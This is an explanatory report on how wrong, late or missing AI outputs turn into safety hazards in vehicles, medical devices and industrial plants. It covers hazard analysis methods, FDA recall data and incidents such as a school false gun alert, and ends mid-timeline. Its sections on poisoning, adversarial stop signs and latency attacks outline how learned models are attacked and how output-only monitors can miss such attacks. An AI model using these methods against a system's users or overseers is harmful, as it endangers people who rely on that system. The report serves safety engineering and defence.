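# How Wrong, Late or Missing Outputs from AI Systems Become Safety Hazards

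## What integrity, availability and safety mean for an AI system

AI software trained on examples now does jobs in which a bad output can hurt someone, such as finding pedestrians for driverless cars, measuring organs on medical scans and monitoring sensor readings in industrial plants. It can fail by delivering a wrong output, which is a loss of integrity, or by delivering its output late or not at all, which is a loss of availability. Both terms come from computer security, where they are grouped with confidentiality, which means keeping information secret. Safety is a separate question of whether either loss injures anyone.

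An AI system has integrity when its outputs are correct and its data, hardware and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) are correct and free of improper changes. It has availability when a usable output arrives at the time someone or something needs it. The usual definition of safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment, comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). That paper defines integrity more narrowly, as the absence of improper alterations, so a model that came out of training with faults still has integrity in that sense if nobody has altered it since. The wider sense used here suits safety work better because a pedestrian faces the same risk from a self-driving car whether a saboteur changed the weights or the training images included too few night scenes.

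Integrity and availability are properties that engineers can largely check on a test bench. Safety depends on more: the brakes, the speed, the road, the people on it. So the properties come apart. Imagine a manufacturer that encrypts every link and signs every update, and whose cars no intruder ever enters. If the pedestrian detector in those cars misses people in wheelchairs, because the training images contained almost none, the cars are secure and unsafe. Now imagine a delivery robot in a locked depot whose computer will not start. It is entirely unavailable, and it harms nobody. Avizienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict and force a trade-off, and a car that stops at every doubt is an easy example. (Stopping only helps where a safe state exists, meaning a condition in which the risk is acceptable without the AI function. An aircraft in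 flight has no equivalent of pulling over.)

### From fault to harm

Several steps separate a defect in a chip from an injured person. A fault is the cause, such as a design mistake, a failing component, bad data or an attack. An error is the part of the system's internal state that the fault has made wrong. A failure happens when the error reaches the system's boundary, so that the service people or other machines receive is no longer correct.

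Safety engineers add two more links, hazard and harm. The international guide on safety terms, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), adopts both definitions. For tracing causes, it is more useful to define a hazard slightly more narrowly, as a state of the whole system that leads to harm in some circumstances. A car that is too close to a person to stop in time is in a hazardous state, even if the person jumps clear and is not harmed.

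Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in the memory that holds a detector's weights. The fault is dormant until a calculation uses that weight. It then produces an error, a set of wrong intermediate values inside the network. Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors cause no failure, because later data overwrite them or redundancy in the system absorbs them. Suppose this error persists and the detector leaves a person off its list, which is a failure of the detector. For the planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed, that failure is an external fault, and the sequence repeats one level up. The planner's picture of the road is now wrong (an error), and the car holds its speed (a failure of the car). The hazard arises only at this point. A designer can break the chain at any step, for instance with a monitor, which checks outputs or timing, or a fallback, which takes over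 when the AI function fails.

Attacks fit the same chain. An attack is a malicious external fault, and it generally needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. Avizienis and colleagues compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw with radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault is natural or human-made and whether it is deliberate. This gives 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. The classification covers sabotage, worn-out parts, honest mistakes and incompetence.

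In a content failure, the information is wrong, while in a timing failure it arrives too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, the service either halts, so that its output stops changing, or becomes erratic. A failure may occur with or without a warning, and the warning mechanism can itself fail by raising false alarms.

In this report, "silent failure" means a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. Avizienis and colleagues would call this an unsignaled failure. They use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.

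### One pedestrian detector, three failures

Hazard analysts often use a list of guidewords to identify possible departures from normal behaviour. The IET's list includes "other than", "too late" and "none", which cover most of the ways a pedestrian detector can fail.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a person is standing in its lane 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 13.9²/14, or about 13.8 metres, to stop. It covers the other 16.2 metres in about 1.2 seconds. If we assume for simplicity that nothing else in the car takes any time, 1.2 seconds is the deadline for the detector's output, after which the output is no longer useful. It is also the tolerance time, which is how long a failure can last before it produces a hazard.

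In the first case, the output is wrong. The detector sends its list on time and in the proper format, but the list omits the person. The message looks the same as a correct report of an empty road, so the planner maintains the car's speed. Missing the person in a single frame matters little, because the detector processes many frames a second and may detect the person in the next one, well within the 1.2 seconds. A miss is dangerous when it persists because nearly identical images produce the same mistake frame after frame. Detecting a pedestrian who does not exist can also hurt people, because it can make the car brake hard in front of a lorry.

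Suppose next that the detector finds the person correctly, but one second late. At 50 km/h the car still stops, with a little over two metres to spare. At 60 km/h the braking distance grows to 19.8 metres, the deadline shrinks to 0.6 seconds, and with the same delay the car hits the person at about 34 km/h. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on computing time, notes that a car that perceives a pedestrian a second late may in effect not have perceived the pedestrian in time to act, depending on its planning horizon and its fallback. That qualification is right, because the same delay can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another.

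The last case is a missing output, as when the detector's program crashes and its messages stop. This should be the easiest failure to catch, since a simple timer in the planner can trigger the fallback when an expected message does not arrive. But a loss of availability in one component can become a loss of integrity in the next, depending on how the engineers built the receiving end. If the planner's code treats a missing list as an empty list, the crash has the same effect as a wrong output, and the car drives on. If the detector freezes and repeats its last list, messages keep arriving on schedule and the timer never fires.

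### Two uses of the word "availability"

Security researchers use these words somewhat differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's objective. An integrity violation forces a model to make predictions that serve the attacker. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system. The third objective, compromising privacy, has little bearing on physical safety. The taxonomy covers only attacks and explicitly excludes accidental flaws such as ordinary inaccuracy.

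The word "reliable" makes the category of availability attacks broad. Poisoning means corrupting a model during training. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an availability attack if it degrades the model's performance on all inputs indiscriminately, and as an integrity attack if it changes the answer on a few chosen inputs. Their early example of an availability attack is a spam filter. Attackers fed it spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages and became useless. A second example, closer to physical danger, involves the detectors that some industrial plants use to look for attacks on their control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on fresh plant data to keep up with gradual changes in the signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss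 real attacks later.

It makes some sense to call a general collapse in accuracy a loss of availability, because an owner who can trust none of a system's outputs has lost the use of it, much as if someone had switched it off. The older definition in Avizienis and colleagues, readiness for *correct* service, supports that reading. This report nevertheless treats such a collapse as a loss of integrity, because the poisoned plant detector still reports on schedule, the operators still act on its reports, and a timer that detects programs that have stopped running doesn't go off. Vassilev and colleagues note that routine measurement of accuracy does catch a broad collapse, because the drop is large. Poisoning aimed at a few inputs is notoriously hard to defend against.

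| Event | Avizienis and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Usage here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data flip the answer on a few chosen inputs | Content failure | Integrity violation | Loss of integrity |
| Poisoned training data ruin accuracy on all inputs | Content failure | Availability breakdown | Loss of integrity |
| An untouched model misses a kind of pedestrian that was rare in its training data | Content failure | Out of scope (no attacker) | Loss of integrity |
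| An attacker's input makes a correct answer arrive after its deadline | Timing failure | Availability breakdown | Loss of availability |
| A power fault silences the computer | Halt failure | Out of scope (no attacker) | Loss of availability |

### What is particular to learned components

All of these terms except NIST's predate modern machine learning. Most still work well for AI systems, but a few are harder to apply to learned components.

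The definition of failure assumes that someone can specify correct service. An engineer can do this for a conventional brake controller and check the code against the specification, but nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The training data stand in for the missing specification, and the component inherits their imperfections along with the assumptions behind the statistical method, as the IET points out. Developers also build such components using methods that differ from those conventional safety standards recommend. This leaves a gap in any demonstration that the component meets accepted good practice, which the IET says developers must fill with other kinds of safety argument. Avizienis and colleagues had already allowed for a system that meets its specification but still fails because the specification described the job badly. With learned components this is close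 to normal, and people will sometimes disagree about whether an output was a failure.

Silent failure is also a bigger problem for AI systems than for conventional software. A conventional program that receives nonsense often crashes or returns an error code, but a neural network that receives an image unlike anything in its training data still returns a label in the usual format. Its confidence score can be high even when the label is wrong. Attackers can cause such errors deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed limit signs, and note that people often don't notice such alterations.

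Some fixed networks take a fixed time to run on a given chip, but Gu and colleagues list many stages whose running time depends on the input. A typical object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates. In common implementations, the work of removing them grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000, so a crowded street can slow the detector down when speed matters most. Other networks set the number of layers as they run, and language models produce text piece by piece until they generate an end marker. A latency attack exploits this dependence on the input to increase computing time, often without changing the answer, so a monitor that checks only answers may miss it.

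### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Naming each kind of failure is much easier than establishing how often it occurs. Medicine has some of the better records, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps public lists of AI-enabled devices and of recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) matched the two lists in the second half of November 2024. They grouped the recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave and used FDA summaries to check whether each device had undergone clinical testing.

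Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) were recalled at least once, with 182 recall events in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors, which are effectively a loss of integrity, caused 109 events. Delay or loss of function caused 44, physical hazards 14 and biochemical hazards 13. Recalls for delay or loss of function covered about 756,000 units, and those for diagnostic or measurement errors about 935,000. The average recall for delay or loss of function was therefore about twice as large, though a few very large recalls could explain the difference. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of the device's clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

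These numbers don't show that 6.3% of devices fail, or that wrong outputs are two and a half times as common as late or missing ones. A failure rate divides failures by uses or hours of operation, and the study has no data on uses or hours. Lee and colleagues also counted recall events rather than failures. They treated each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single defect that affects several products adds several events. One event may stand for thousands of bad readings, or for a flaw that the manufacturer found before it hurt anyone.

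A recall is also a legal category. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, the term covers on-site corrections as well as removals, and users do not always have to stop using the product. FDA definitions exclude withdrawals over minor violations, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that were not labeled "recall". Failures that nobody has noticed do not appear in recall data.

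A recall of an AI-enabled device also does not necessarily mean that its AI failed. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls and found software root causes in only 75 of them, or 46%. Even those software faults may lie outside the learned model. Another 37 recalls were still under investigation by the manufacturer, and the remainder included faults in hardware design and in production.

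The totals also depend on the method. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a similar FDA list that ended in August 2024 and counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, or 4.8%. They coded problems from adverse-event reports and safety notices rather than the manufacturers' stated causes, and output errors were no longer the most common problem. Problems of use affected 12 of the recalled devices, software problems 11 and output problems 10. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures of Lee and colleagues, which is not the same as disputing them. TechTarget reported that the number of AI-enabled devices with FDA approval had passed 1,200 by July 2025, so both studies describe an earlier and smaller market.

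The mix of devices also affects the ratio of 109 to 44. About three quarters of the devices that Ren and colleagues studied belong to radiology, where the product is a measurement or an image and a wrong one is the obvious reason for a recall. The ratio therefore can't be assumed to hold for cars or industrial plants.

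## Listing the hazards before looking for causes

The builder of a driverless shuttle can't use recall data that come mostly from radiology to judge whether wrong outputs or missing ones are the greater danger, and has to work that out from the job the AI function does. Engineers call this hazard analysis. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it as the first step in the usual safety assessment, and the risk ratings, safeguards and tests all build on it.

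Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, warn that analysts who write causes such as "brake failure" into their list of hazards narrow the search too early and overlook less obvious causes. This matters even more with learned components. Nobody can list in advance every reason why a neural network might miss a pedestrian, but an engineer who has never looked inside the network can work out what the shuttle will do if the network misses one. Leaving causes out also keeps the list short. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, examined nine groups of driver-assistance functions for city buses and found 694 scenarios that could lead to a dangerous command, but only 18 vehicle-level hazards.

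### From the function's job to a tolerance time

The analyst first writes down what the function controls or advises, and who or what acts on its output. For a pedestrian detector, this could be "gives the planner the list of people in the road, which the planner uses to decide whether to brake". "Detects pedestrians" would be too vague because it leaves out how the output is used.

The next step is to ask what the whole system does if that output is wrong, late, missing, or stopped too soon. Each answer needs a context, because the same brake command is correct before a crossing and dangerous on a clear motorway. Any answer that describes a state that could lead to harm goes on the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard's description, because the description should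 specify what unsafe means.

The next step is to rate each hazard. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, uses three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and is the likelihood of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure occurs. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means difficult or impossible to control (for instance, fewer than 90% of average drivers could avert the harm). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the design work must be, from A (least) to D (most). S3, E4 and C3 give level D, and each step down in any rating lowers the level by one.

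These ratings depend heavily on the setting. In situations involving pedestrians and cyclists, Becker and colleagues generally rated severity and exposure higher for buses than for cars. Most cars seldom cross railway tracks, but a bus on a fixed route may cross them on every trip, and the standard gave no guidance on this. The trained bus driver improved controllability, which largely offset the higher ratings, and no function was rated above level C. Becker and colleagues warn that this may not hold for highly automated buses with no driver on board.

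ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, which leaves a gap for AI. A detector that works as trained but meets a scene it can't handle has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, as the National Academies explain. One hazard list can serve both standards because the hazards don't depend on the cause.

The last step is to set a tolerance time for each hazard. The nearest term in ISO 26262 is the fault tolerant time interval, the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. It proposes a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed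 and visibility, with a threshold that marks the start of the event. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but because it is a number, other engineers can challenge it.

### Hazards without a broken part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) organises these questions around control. It assumes that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as specified. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a Lufthansa A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993, in a crosswind and on a wet runway. The aircraft's software blocked the braking systems until it detected signs of a landing, such as 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots. The wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the reverse thrust nine seconds late, 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered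 the weight threshold to 2 tons.

An STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back, including people and organisations. In the third step, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some context. They look for causes only in the fourth step.

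A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an airliner's automatic brakes:

- The controller doesn't give the command. (The brakes stay off during the landing roll.)
- It gives the command when it shouldn't, or gives it with the wrong strength or direction. (The brakes come on during take-off.)
- It gives the command too early, too late or out of order. (The brakes come on too long after touchdown.)
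- It stops the command too soon or continues it too long. (The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.)

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. The categories correspond closely to missing, wrong, late and prematurely stopped outputs, but only for the component that gives the command. A detector that overlooks a person and one that has crashed can both lead to the same missing brake command from the planner. A loss of integrity and a loss of availability can therefore be a single entry in the hazard list, and the analyst separates them later, when looking for causes.

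STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts record an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. They don't estimate how likely the action is. Each entry lists the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. Analysts reverse each entry to get a requirement, such as "the brakes must not come on during a normal take-off".

### Choosing between STPA and failure mode and effects analysis

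Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting from the parts. Analysts list the components or process steps, how each can fail, and the effects of each failure. They score each failure mode for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores into a risk priority number, which they use to decide what to fix first. STPA produces no such ranking. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) compares the two methods and notes that STPA does not focus on reliability or likelihood.

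Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI behaviour because it assumes random failures with measured rates. A camera connector fails randomly, but a network that has never learned to recognise wheelchairs fails systematically, whenever one appears. An analyst can measure the network's error rate on a test set and enter it in the FMEA, but that rate depends on how many wheelchairs the test set contains.

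The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is mixed. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, plus many others, at a much lower cost. But Leveson developed STPA, and Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from FMEA and STPA when they compared the two on the same forward collision avoidance system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which fits the bus study, where 59 control actions produced 476 unsafe ones.

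Large counts do not mean that an analysis is thorough, either. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) lists 176 hazards and 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated vehicle, almost the reverse of the proportions in the bus study. The most likely reason is that the two teams divided up the problem differently.

STPA is the better choice for the learned function and wherever software, people and machines interact. It can also start before a detailed design exists. FMEA is better for the supporting sensors, power supplies, connectors and computers, where failure rates are available and the main question is which part to duplicate. The driverless-car company Waymo (2020) uses both, and values STPA for hazards that arise from non-obvious interactions between components. For a small advisory tool, one page of answers to the questions above may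 be enough.

### An STPA of a learned drone controller

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted form of the method to a simulated delivery drone. They trained a neural network to fly the drone through a forest and land it, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards). The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

A single network handled the entire flight, so there were no separate controllers to put in a diagram. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) had found the same difficulty across the field in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, as none of the studies they surveyed divided a system more finely than whole components. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divided the flight into phases and published results for the obstacle avoidance phase. They identified four unsafe actions: the drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve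 when there was none and fail to recover, react too late, or react too weakly.

In tests with increasing wind, the drone got past a single tree in every run in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, in 95% of runs at 4.5, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of runs. The main problem was that the drone reacted too strongly or too weakly. All 20 flights past the single tree in still air succeeded, but the drone still broke the 0.25-metre limit. Breaking it was a listed hazard that didn't lead to a loss, so the success rate didn't reflect it.

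Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is too generous, because the drone failed one run in twenty at that wind speed. Even 20 successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%, since a drone that fails that often would still complete all 20 runs about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The published tests also varied only the wind and the obstacles. Late reactions were on the list, and the method allows for sensor delays of up to five frames, but the paper gives no results for delays and doesn't report whether retraining in wind helped.

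### A shuttle with 23 metres to stop

A driverless shuttle is carrying standing passengers at 50 km/h, so v = 13.89 m/s, and it can brake at a = 6 m/s². An obstacle appears d = 23 metres ahead. Once the brakes take hold, the shuttle needs this distance to stop:

v²/2a = 192.9/12 ≈ 16.1 m

That leaves 6.9 metres, which the shuttle covers in 0.5 seconds. If the total delay before braking is 0.5 seconds, the shuttle just stops. If the delay is t = 1.0 second, the shuttle travels 13.9 metres at full speed and has only 9.1 metres left for braking. Its speed on impact is:

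√(v² − 2a(d − vt)) = √(192.9 − 12 × 9.11) ≈ 9.1 m/s, or about 33 km/h

The first moments past the deadline matter most. If the delay is 0.6 seconds, a tenth of a second too long, the shuttle hits the obstacle at 15 km/h.

The half second has to cover every step from camera to brakes. If the other components take 0.3 seconds, the detector can fail for only 0.2 seconds, or two frames at ten frames a second. Driving more slowly is an easy way to gain time. At 40 km/h the shuttle needs 10.3 metres to stop, and the permissible delay grows to 1.1 seconds.

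Braking at 6 m/s², or about 0.6 g, is also hard enough to throw standing passengers off their feet, and Becker and colleagues call for limits on deceleration to protect them. But at a gentler 3 m/s², the shuttle needs 32 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at 27 km/h even with no delay. To stop in time at this rate with a half-second delay, it would have to travel at no more than about 37 km/h.

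The hazard table below uses these figures. The ratings are illustrative, and another team might reasonably choose different ones.

| Command | Situation | Hazard | Ratings and ASIL | Tolerance time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake command missing | Person 23 m ahead | Shuttle cannot stop; impact at 50 km/h | S3, E4, C3: D | 0.5 s |
| Brake command 1.0 s late | Person 23 m ahead | Impact at 33 km/h | S3, E4, C3: D | 0.5 s |
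| Braking too weak (3 m/s² after 0.5 s) | Person 23 m ahead | Impact at 35 km/h | S3, E4, C3: D | None |
| Braking stopped too soon (after 1 s) | Person 23 m ahead, 0.5 s already used | Shuttle rolls on; impact at 28 km/h | S3, E4, C3: D | None |
| Hard braking with no obstacle | Clear road, passengers standing | Passengers fall | S2, E4, C3: C | A fraction of a second |
| Braking continued too long | Shuttle is on a railway crossing | Shuttle blocks the track | S3, E4, C2: C | Until the next train |
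| Drive command at the wrong time | Passenger in the open doorway | Shuttle moves during boarding | S2, E4, C2: B | A fraction of a second |

Becker and colleagues identified the open-door hazard as one that buses have but cars do not. The railway crossing gets an E4 because this shuttle's route crosses the track on every trip. With a trained driver on board, the first four rows might drop to C2 and therefore to level C. The shuttle can't simply brake whenever it is in doubt, because braking appears in the table as both a remedy and a hazard.

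### An alert, a plant controller and an emergency shutdown

A shuttle's planner turns outputs directly into motion. In other roles the same questions lead to different answers.

Suppose software monitors hospital patients and alerts a clinician when one seems to be getting worse. A false alert usually leads only to an unnecessary examination, and a delay of a few minutes may not matter if the illness develops over hours. If the software crashes and alerts go missing, patients still get ordinary care as long as nurses check them every hour, but nobody may be watching them if the hospital has cut back those checks because it has the software. When the software recommends a treatment, wrong advice can be worse than none, because a busy clinician may follow a plausible but harmful recommendation.

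An AI controller in an industrial plant might adjust the flow of cooling water to a reactor whose contents give off heat. If its commands stop, the effect depends on the valve. If the valve springs open when it loses its signal, the reactor cools and a batch is perhaps ruined. A missing output is then fairly harmless, and a wrong command to close the valve is much worse. If the valve instead stays where it was, the temperature may climb. At 2 °C a minute, with a margin of 20 °C, the tolerance time is ten minutes, 1,200 times the shuttle's. An operator can do a great deal in that time, but only after noticing the problem. A missing signal can set off an alarm at once, whereas a wrong command may go unquestioned for most of the ten minutes.

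A protective function, such as one that shuts down the same reactor in an emergency, rarely has to act, so a failed one looks the same as a working one until it is needed. A missing output is usually the worst failure. Engineers rate such functions by their probability of failure on demand, as Khlaaf explains. If an emergency arises once in ten years and the function fails in one emergency out of 100, the plant will face an unprotected emergency about once in 1,000 years. A needless shutdown usually only interrupts production, but needless emergency braking, which is also a protective function, can injure people in a shuttle full of standing passengers.

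### What hazard lists tend to leave out

Switching something off does not always make it safe, though analysts often assume it does. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries with their engines off, the ferries' motion triggered the device. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

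The ferries also show that analysing a single vehicle misses hazards that arise when many fail together. One disabled car is a nuisance, but a deck full of them stopped a transport system. Vehicles that share software can likewise all stop at once, so the shuttle's table needs another row for a fleet-wide stop, with hazards such as blocked ambulance routes.

Analysts also commonly leave out the people who have come to rely on the output. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots, who expected them to deploy as always, increased engine power to stop sooner. This instead pushed the aircraft forward, into a highway embankment. An analyst who considered only the machine would have predicted a longer landing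 roll.

People rely more on an AI system as they use it. Hospitals drop checks that seem redundant, and operators lose practice at tasks they no longer perform. A missing output can therefore do more harm over time even if the software hasn't changed, so analysts should revisit the hazard list after the system has been in use for a while.

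## Tracing wrong outputs to what the system was shown

Once the hazard list is settled, the analyst works backwards from each hazard to its causes. A brake command may be missing because the detector received a misleading image, even though its weights are unchanged and its computer is running normally. Replacing the computer or reinstalling the software will not fix the problem, because the same input will produce the same wrong output.

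### Faulty, blocked and miscalibrated sensors

Sensor faults are most dangerous when the data still look plausible. If a camera's cable breaks, the camera sends nothing, and a timer can detect that. If mud covers part of the lens, the camera keeps sending pictures, but they don't show whatever is behind the mud, such as a cyclist. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Bad weather can therefore impair both sensors at once, even when the designers meant them to back each other up.

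A miscalibrated sensor is harder to notice. Suppose a car estimates distance from how far below the horizon a person's feet appear. With the camera 1.5 metres above the road and the person 30 metres ahead, the angle is 2.9 degrees. If a knock has tilted the camera down by half a degree, the software measures 2.4 degrees and calculates a distance of 36 metres. The error shrinks as the car gets closer, but some remains. At 50 km/h, with brakes that need 13.8 metres to stop the car, a planner that waited until the last moment would start braking at 12.7 metres and hit the person at about 14 km/h. A well-designed planner brakes earlier, which absorbs small calibration errors. A sideways error can matter more at long range. Two degrees shift an object 50 metres away by 1.7 metres, about half a lane, which is enough for the planner to place a lorry stopped in the lane on the hard shoulder.

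Errors can also spread from one sensor to another. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against vehicles and drones, notes that some vehicles use satellite positioning to correct the distortion that their own motion causes in lidar data. A forged position can therefore corrupt the lidar data too, and a faulty receiver would presumably do the same. Some drone makers fit several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so that one vibration doesn't disrupt them all.

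### Injury reports about surgical navigation

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. A Reuters investigation, republished in full by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the change. Since then it has received at least 100 such reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

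According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury.

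Integra is right that such reports can prove little. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, so the yearly rate grew about ninefold. But without the number of operations, nobody can tell whether the device became more dangerous or was just used more often.

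It is also unclear whether the learned part could have caused the alleged errors. Acclarent described it as software that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. The system shows where an instrument is by tracking it and aligning it with the patient's scan. If a reference marker slips after the alignment, the displayed position could shift even if every model works correctly. But mislabelled anatomy could mislead a surgeon in much the same way, so this doesn't rule out the AI as a cause.

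A wrong display causes injury only when a surgeon acts on it. In the first stroke case, in June 2022, the surgeon was using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. The patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, the injury required a wrong display, a surgeon who trusted it, and other checks that failed to reveal the error in time. The second patient's lawsuit alleges that Acclarent had earlier aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and released it despite a warning. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

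Reports about other devices also fail to separate errors by the model from problems elsewhere in the system. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that the device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the other reports to the way the data were displayed.

### Conditions unlike the training data

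A sensor can work perfectly and still deliver inputs that the training data did not prepare the model to handle. Engineers call this distribution shift. One example is the simulated delivery drone that hit more trees as the wind rose. A hospital that buys a new scanner may get images with a different texture from those in the training set. Sometimes the inputs look the same but their meaning changes, as when a reactor's catalyst ages and a temperature that was once normal becomes a sign of trouble. In each case the error rate rises above the rate measured in testing, but the outputs look the same as before.

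A change in how often something occurs is easy to overlook, because no single image looks unfamiliar. Suppose a gun detector recognises 99% of guns and raises a false alarm on 1% of other images. On a test set in which half the images contain a gun, 99% of its alerts are correct. If only one image in 10,000 contains a gun, about 1% of its alerts are correct. A confidence score learned from the test set's mix of images will be far too high when guns are this rare.

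To find such shifts, people have to keep testing a product after it goes on sale. FDA scientists used to check whether medical models got worse over time, but former staff told Reuters that the unit doing this work lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists after cuts began in early 2025.

### A gun alert at Kenwood High School

Since 2023, public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have used Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old waiting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps after football practice.

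Accounts differ on what caused the false alert. Omnilert's spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The state's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag, had set off the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*. Either way, the camera worked, and an ordinary scene resembled a dangerous one.

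The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for two details from a lawsuit that the four students involved filed in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's own staff look at the image and approve the alert (lawsuit) |
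| 7:04 pm | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers (lawsuit) |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

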